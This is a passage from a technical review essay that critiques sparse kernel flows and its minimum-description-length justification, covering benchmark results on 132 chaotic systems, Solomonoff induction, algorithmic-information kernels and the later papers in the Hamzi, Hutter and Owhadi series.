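Yang and colleagues choose λ by three-fold cross-validation. For each of the values 0, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, they remove a third of the series, learn the kernel on the rest and forecast the missing part, repeating this for each third. They keep the value with the lowest average forecasting error. Hamzi and colleagues want to free the method from cross-validation, which it uses both to choose λ and when it halves the data.

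An absolute-value penalty can sometimes be a description length. In *Minimum Description Length Principle in Supervised Learning with Application to Lasso*, Kawakita and Takeuchi (2016) give conditions for this in the lasso, which is linear regression with such a penalty. Their theory uses a log-loss as the data term and requires the lengths L assigned to the rounded parameter values to satisfy Kraft's inequality. This inequality, which holds for every decodable code, says that the sum of exp(−L) over these values is at most 1. With their technique, the plain sum of absolute values does not qualify, so they use a weighted sum that depends on the inputs. Under these conditions, a shorter total description guarantees a smaller bound on the prediction error.

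Sparse kernel flows does not meet these conditions. Its data term is ρ, and the candidates for λ include 0, which would assign the same description length to infinitely many settings of the weights. A derivation along these lines would have to start from the full code length and set the penalty using a code instead of forecasting error.

### The tests on 132 chaotic systems

The main evidence for the method comes from the same paper by Yang and colleagues, published in *Physica D* in 2024. They tested it on 132 chaotic systems from a public library, drawn from fields such as biochemistry, fluid mechanics and astrophysics. They used 7,200 samples of each system and predicted its next state from the last five.

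The starting kernel was a weighted sum of 21 functions with more than 30 inner parameters. The functions included linear, polynomial, Gaussian, periodic and triangular ones. The algorithm alternated between improving the inner parameters with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the inner parameters fixed. Yang and colleagues compared four methods:

- a Gaussian kernel with its width fixed at 0.5
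- a Gaussian kernel with its width learned by kernel flows
- regular kernel flows on all 21 functions, with λ = 0
- sparse kernel flows on the same functions

They measured the error with the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE) and the Hausdorff distance. SMAPE divides each error by the average size of the true and predicted values. The Hausdorff distance compares the true and reconstructed trajectories as sets of points, and equals the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other.

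Yang and colleagues look at three systems in detail.

| System | SMAPE, regular | SMAPE, sparse | Hausdorff distance, regular | Hausdorff distance, sparse | Functions kept out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeerRNN | 0.0284 | 0.0048 | 0.1164 | 0.0333 | 4 |
| Duffing | 0.0560 | 0.0075 | 0.0425 | 0.0043 | 2 |
| Lorenz | 0.0372 | 0.0097 | 0.0130 | 0.0056 | 3 |

Regular kernel flows kept all 21 functions, with most weights near 0.7. The sparse version discarded most of the functions, but in each case kept more than the single kernel that the criterion with ½ log N would allow.

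Yang and colleagues report that sparse kernel flows had the lowest SMAPE in 120 of the 132 systems, the trained Gaussian in 9 and regular kernel flows in 3. These totals do not match their full table of errors. Regular kernel flows has a lower SMAPE than the sparse version in at least 24 systems, and one of the two Gaussian kernels has the lowest in three others, so the sparse version can be best in at most 105. The table's best-method column often disagrees with the errors beside it. For the Coullet system, it lists regular kernel flows, with an error of 0.0155, although the sparse version's error is 0.0031.

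Going by the printed errors, sparse kernel flows is still best on about three quarters of the systems. Some of its gains are large, such as the cut in SMAPE from 0.83 to 0.016 on the Halvorsen system. Its losses to regular kernel flows are mostly small in absolute terms, such as 0.028 against 0.006 on the Tsucs2 system. No method could forecast the LiuChen system, where the errors ranged from 41 to 56.

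The comparison favors the sparse version, because Yang and colleagues tuned λ for forecasting accuracy and the other methods had no such setting. The candidates included λ = 0, which gives regular kernel flows, so they could choose that whenever the penalty did not help. A Gaussian kernel with a width of 0.5 for every system is also a weak baseline.

The theory requires positive definite kernels, but some of the 21 functions are not positive definite. For example, √(‖x − x′‖² + c²) grows with distance. With c = 1, it equals 1 for an input paired with itself and about 1.41 for two inputs at distance 1. Giving those two inputs weights of 1 and −1 produces a quadratic form of 1 + 1 − 2.83 = −0.83, which could not be negative for a positive definite kernel. Three of the four functions kept for BeerRNN are not positive definite in general. Interpolation with such functions can work well, so the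 forecasts may be sound. But the sum of these functions need not have an RKHS norm or define a Gaussian process, and without those, ρ need not lie between 0 and 1 or be interpretable as a likelihood.

The experiments show that pruning a large set of functions often improves forecasts, but they do not test the MDL derivation, because Yang and colleagues report no code lengths and do not try the penalty of ½ log N. A test would select kernels by minimizing the full code length plus that penalty, and check whether they forecast better than kernels chosen by ρ, maximum likelihood or cross-validation.

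### Later comparisons

More recent comparisons have not filled this gap. Lengyel and colleagues left the large collection of chaotic systems to future work. *Stochastic Kernel Mode Decomposition*, from November 2026, lists sparse kernel flows among several ways to design a kernel but does not rank these methods.

Other researchers have compared the Gaussian kernel with a diffusion-maps kernel, which adapts to the geometry of the data. In *Learning solution operator of dynamical systems with diffusion maps kernel ridge regression* (2025), the diffusion-maps kernel kept forecasts of a chaotic system accurate for longer than the Gaussian at every sample size but one. Its forecasts also stayed accurate for longer than those of a random-feature model trained on 50,000 points, although it used only about 4,000 for training and validation combined. The advantage was less clear in *Learning dynamical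 systems from noisy data with Weak-form Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026). On one high-dimensional data set, the two kernels performed about equally well over short periods. Over longer periods, the diffusion-maps kernel had the smaller error, but its forecasts tended to be too smooth. These results confirm that the choice of kernel matters, but they are not evidence about sparsity or description length.

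### The conjecture about covering numbers

Hamzi and colleagues conjecture that the best number of data points "corresponds to the concept of covering numbers". The covering number of a set at radius ε is the smallest number of balls of that radius that cover it. An interval of length 1 needs 5 balls of radius 0.1, since each covers a length of 0.2. For a square, halving the radius roughly quadruples the covering number.

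Covering numbers are closely related to code lengths, because identifying one ball out of M takes a code of length log M. At radius 1/√N, the interval needs about √N/2 balls, whose logarithm is ½ log N minus a constant, which is again the code length of a parameter. For data points, the covering number plausibly counts the points worth keeping, because inputs in the same ball are so similar that one can represent the rest.

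Hamzi and colleagues do not say which set to cover, at what radius, or in what sense the number of points would be best, and they offer no proof. In the noise-free setting that Chen and colleagues analysed, the prediction error keeps falling as points are added, at least with a suitable kernel. A best finite number would therefore have to balance accuracy against the storage or processing that the data requires, and Hamzi and colleagues do not define a measure of those requirements.

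## Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff's prior and the later papers

Kolmogorov complexity, the ideal penalty in MDL, has a similar role in universal induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff's method combines every computable explanation of the data into a prediction, rather than choosing one model, and gives shorter explanations more weight.

### Averaging over programs or choosing one

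Suppose that a universal computer reads its program from a stream of fair coin tosses. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. A given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so M(x) is the sum of 2^−ℓ over all programs whose output begins with x, leaving out those that merely extend another program in the sum. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that one can also write such a prior as a weighted average of probability models:

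M(x) = Σ w_Q Q(x)

Hamzi and colleagues compare MDL with a mixture of this form, using the weights w_Q = 2^−KC(Q). Minimising −log₂ Q(x) + KC(Q) is the same as maximising 2^−KC(Q) Q(x), so MDL keeps only the largest term of the sum. The sum is at least as large as this term, so the mixture's code is never longer than MDL's.

The longer of the two programs for 10101010 has 12 more digits, so if each digit adds one bit, it gets 1/4,096 of the shorter one's weight. After nine digits, MDL uses only the shorter program and predicts a 0 with certainty, while a mixture of the two programs gives a 1 a probability of 1/4,097. If the tenth digit is a 1, its code length is about 12 bits under the mixture and infinite under MDL, which gave it zero probability.

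The mixture's total code length exceeds that of any model Q in the sum by at most −log₂ w_Q bits. For a weight of 2^−50, this is 50 bits, however long the data are. If the data come from a computable probability distribution, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

No computable method can match this. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs it and always outputs the digit with the lower predicted probability. The resulting sequence is generated by a program of fixed length, but the predictor needs at least one bit for every digit.

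### From the universal mixture to an algorithm

Getting from Solomonoff's prior to sparse kernel flows takes five replacements, and each removes part of these guarantees.

1. A single model replaces the mixture. MDL's code for the whole data set is still at most KC(Q) bits longer than the code based on any model Q. Hamzi and colleagues also cite general proofs that MDL is consistent. But the bound no longer covers predictions made one digit at a time, as the tenth digit in the example shows.
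2. Weighted sums of chosen kernels replace all computable models, which ends universality. A short program prints the digits of π, so the universal mixture eventually predicts them. A Gaussian process whose kernel scores how close two positions are would find no usable pattern in them. At best, the method can now do nearly as well as the best weighted sum of the kernels on the list.
3. The parameter count replaces KC(Q). The allowance relative to a given kernel now grows with log N, instead of staying constant. The count also misses regularities among the parameters. If all 21 weights in Yang and colleagues' experiments were equal, a program could state the value once and repeat it, but the count would still add 93 nats for 7,200 samples, compared with 4.4 for one weight. It also leaves out the cost of saying which kernels have non-zero weights. Choosing 4 out of 21 takes 8.7 nats, almost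 as much as the 9.2 nats that the count adds for four weights at N = 100.
4. The sum of absolute weights replaces the count. The bound of −log₂ w_Q need no longer hold, because the tuned penalty need not be the length of any decodable code.
5. The kernel flows loss ρ replaces −log Q. The bounds on code length apply only to the log-loss, so even a perfect penalty would not restore them.

Putnam's argument shows that any algorithm must give up universality, which happens at the second replacement. The last two replacements were avoidable, because the full Gaussian code length and a decodable code for the weights would have kept a guarantee relative to the kernels on the list.

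### Whether the ideal justifies the practice

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue for Solomonoff induction, which they say combines algorithmic information theory with Bayesian reasoning and has excellent theoretical results. Hamzi and colleagues cite the treatise when they call Occam's razor one of the few indispensable principles of science. Without it, they write, complicated theories that explain past data but have no predictive power would thrive. Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that the universal prior could be a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate.

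Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction supports Occam's razor. The convergence proof requires only that every model have some positive weight, so it would also work with weights that ignored simplicity. The same family of priors has other mathematical descriptions, in which a short program is not automatically a probable one. The probabilities also depend on the choice of universal computer. For any two computers, the difference in complexity stays below a constant, but that constant depends on the pair and can be arbitrarily large, so the probabilities they assign to a given sequence can differ by any factor.

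The first point has a partial reply. If the weights are positive and add up to at most 1, only finitely many models can have a weight above any given level, so the weights must eventually fall along any list of models ordered by complexity. This is a preference for simplicity, but a very weak one, and it does not help to choose between four kernels and five.

Sterkenburg also rejects the prior as an ideal for machine learning. Any computable method counts as an approximation to it, given a suitable universal computer and limits on computation. Each approximation also loses the reliability on all computable data that made the ideal attractive. Sterkenburg concludes that researchers would do better to examine the inductive bias of their methods, the assumptions about the data that every learning method has to make.

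For sparse kernel flows, much of that bias comes from the list of kernels. If four kernels in fixed proportions describe a system well, listing their combination as a single kernel means the penalty covers one weight instead of four. At N = 7,200 this saves 13.3 nats, and the saving grows with N, whereas the effect of changing the programming language stays bounded. The description-length argument does not determine which kernels belong on the list.

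### Similarity as a short conversion

In an appendix, Hamzi and colleagues draw a second link between the two fields, separate from model selection. They propose to measure similarity by the conditional complexity KC(x|y), the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. If x is a random string of 1,000 bits and y is a copy with one wrong bit, the program only has to specify the position of the error, which takes about 10 bits plus a constant. If y is unrelated to x, the program needs about 1,000 bits.

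Unlike a kernel, conditional complexity is small for similar objects, and it is not symmetric. Deleting a long random string takes a very short program, but recreating it from nothing takes a long one. Hutter (2025), in *Properties of Algorithmic Information Distance*, studies the symmetric version

d_K(x, y) = max(KC(x|y), KC(y|x))

with a small constant added for x ≠ y, which makes it an exact metric. The natural way to turn it into a kernel is exp(−λd_K²), the Gaussian kernel with a different distance. This is positive definite for every λ > 0 exactly when the distance is Euclidean, meaning that one can represent the objects as points whose straight-line distances equal d_K.

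Hutter proved that d_K is not Euclidean on the set of all strings. The proof starts with the strings 000, 001, 010 and 100 and counts the positions where they differ. 000 is at distance 1 from each of the others, which are at distance 2 from one another. In Euclidean space, a point at distance 1 from two points that are 2 apart must be their midpoint. So 000 would be the midpoint of 001 and 010, and also of 001 and 100. That would put 010 and 100 in the same place, although they are 2 apart.

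Replacing each digit with a long block transfers the contradiction to d_K. This uses six unrelated random blocks of s bits, one for each digit value at each of the three positions. Converting one string into another then takes about s bits for every position that differs. The errors grow only like log s, so the distances divided by s approach 1 and 2 again.

A calculation with distances of exactly 1 and 2 shows why the condition includes "for every λ". At λ = 0.1, weights of 3 for 000 and −1 for each of the other three strings give a quadratic form of −0.27, so the kernel is not positive definite. It is valid on these four strings when λ is about 0.35 or higher, and a large enough λ gives a valid kernel on all strings. Hutter notes that at most 2^r strings lie within distance r of any given string, so for large λ a string's scores with all other strings add up to less than 1, its score with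 itself. But such a kernel treats almost all strings as unrelated, so it is useless for learning.

Hutter showed that d_K raised to any power above 0.3 is not Euclidean. This includes the square root, so the kernel without the square, exp(−λd_K), is also invalid for some λ. Whether some smaller power is Euclidean remains open.

Hutter proves that for any finite set of points in Euclidean space, there are strings whose d_K distances match the distances between the points up to a common scale, with a relative error that vanishes as the strings get longer. He suggests that one could use exp(−λd_K²) on such sets of strings. In practice, however, the data set determines the strings, and the theorem does not guarantee that their d_K distances are Euclidean.

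### Part II: compressors and dependence

Since d_K is uncomputable, applications replace it with the output of a compression program. For two strings x and y, write a for the smaller of their compressed lengths, b for the larger, and c for the compressed length of the pair. The normalized compression distance is

NCD(x, y) = (c − a) / b

Two files that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately have a distance of 0.25 if they compress to 130 bytes together, and a distance of 1 if they compress to 220. In Part II, Hamzi, Hutter and Owhadi design kernels from this distance and from conditional complexity for tasks such as clustering and density estimation.

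They also state that the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) "approximates" algorithmic mutual information, KC(x) + KC(y) − KC(x, y), which is the number of bits saved by describing two objects together. HSIC applies to random variables. It uses a kernel for each variable to measure how far their joint distribution is from the one they would have if they were independent. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

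The two quantities need not be close. Suppose one variable takes n values with equal probability, the other is an exact copy, and the kernel equals 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise. Then HSIC is (n − 1)/n², while Shannon's mutual information is log₂ n. For a simple distribution, Shannon's mutual information equals the average algorithmic mutual information up to a constant.

| Number of values n | Mutual information (bits) | HSIC |
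|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.059 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.001 |

The shared information rises while HSIC falls towards zero. Both can detect dependence, but HSIC does not estimate the number of shared bits.

The claim became weaker over time. In a talk in Cambridge in May 2025, Hamzi (2025) said that HSIC "can be interpreted as an approximation". The October 2026 instalment, *Bridging Machine Learning and Algorithmic Information Theory, Part VII* (Hamzi, Hutter and Owhadi, 2026), connects HSIC with shared algorithmic information only under explicit conditions. Little shared algorithmic information on average implies a small HSIC. The converse needs further assumptions about the kernels and the possible values because, as the table shows, HSIC can be small even when there is a great deal of shared information.

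### Part VII: kernels that are guaranteed to be valid

Part VII also corrects the kernels of Part II. The formula exp(−γ NCD) need not be positive definite, and testing on data cannot establish that it always is. Hamzi and colleagues use a known repair based on landmarks, a fixed set of reference strings. They give each string x a score exp(−γ NCD(x, ω)) against each landmark ω. To compute the kernel for two strings, they multiply the strings' scores against each landmark and average the products. The kernel's quadratic form is then an average of squares, so it is never negative.

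The ideal version, the Solomonoff kernel, uses every halting program ω as a landmark:

K(x, y) = Σ 2^−|ω| · 2^−KC(x|ω) · 2^−KC(y|ω)

Here |ω| is the length of the program. Two strings score highly if the same short programs help to produce both. The main result, which Hamzi and colleagues credit to Part IV and prove again, is that K(x, y) equals 2^−KC(x, y) up to constant factors. The lower bound holds because the shortest program for the pair is a landmark, and both strings follow from it with a few extra instructions, so its term alone contributes a fixed fraction of 2^−KC(x, y). The upper bound holds because the scores of all pairs add up to at most 1 and can be approximated from below, and the universal prior on pairs is at least as large, up to a constant factor, as any weighting with these two properties.

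The unnormalised kernel mixes similarity with simplicity. Two unrelated strings, each of complexity 20, score about 2^−40, while a string of complexity 1,000 scores about 2^−1,000 with itself. Part VII therefore includes a normalised version that gives every string a score of 1 with itself. Since KC(x, y) is roughly KC(x) + KC(y|x), the normalised score is roughly 2^−a, where a is the average of KC(x|y) and KC(y|x). This is the similarity score suggested in the appendix of the 2024 paper, in a form guaranteed to be a kernel. It is still uncomputable, and Hamzi and colleagues have not proved in general that the compression-based kernels approach it.

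Hamzi and colleagues also found that whether a Solomonoff kernel is characteristic depends on the universal computer. A kernel is characteristic if its average features differ for any two different probability distributions. They constructed one universal computer whose kernel is not characteristic even on a set of only two strings, and another whose kernel is characteristic on the set of all strings. The two kernels differ by at most constant factors, so Sterkenburg's worry about the choice of computer applies to kernels too. The experiments in Part VII use synthetic data, and Hamzi and colleagues write that these experiments provide no evidence that their methods are generally better than others.

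### The rest of the series and the 2024 derivation

*Stochastic Kernel Mode Decomposition* briefly describes several of the other papers. The 2025 preprint *Learning theory from the view-point of algorithmic information theory* relates description length to kernel spectra and learning rates. Part IV, written with Andrew Wilson and published in *Physica D* in August 2026, uses program lengths as weights in the covariances of Gaussian processes. Part V, a 2026 preprint, develops a learning theory for these processes and tests it numerically. According to Part VII, Part VI extends the work to deep architectures.

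Judging by these descriptions, the later papers build new kernels but do not fix the argument for sparse kernel flows. The contributions listed in Part VII do not include a correction for the missing determinant or a test comparing kernels chosen by code length with kernels chosen by ρ. *Stochastic Kernel Mode Decomposition*, by Hamzi and Owhadi, still describes kernel flows as a comparison of fits across subsamples.

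In a related paper, *Category-Native Solomonoff Approximation*, Hamzi and Hutter (2026) come closest to testing description length as a guide to prediction. They sorted strings into groups, preferring groupings that preserved the compression distances and had short descriptions. When they classified patterns from cellular automata, which are simple rule-based systems, this criterion put everything into one group, so accuracy was no better than chance. Selecting with validation data, with the option of keeping the ungrouped distances, avoided this collapse but did not beat the plain compression kernel. On a set of text messages, the original compression distances predicted well, but the groups mixed spam with ordinary messages, and even the best grouping chosen with hindsight stayed at chance.

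The first failure is not direct evidence against the 2024 criterion, because the grouping criterion ignored the labels, whereas ρ uses the outputs. But Hamzi and Hutter conclude that a supervised task needs a term for predictive performance, and they guard against collapse by validating on held-out data. The 2024 paper had tried to remove the need for such validation as a justification.
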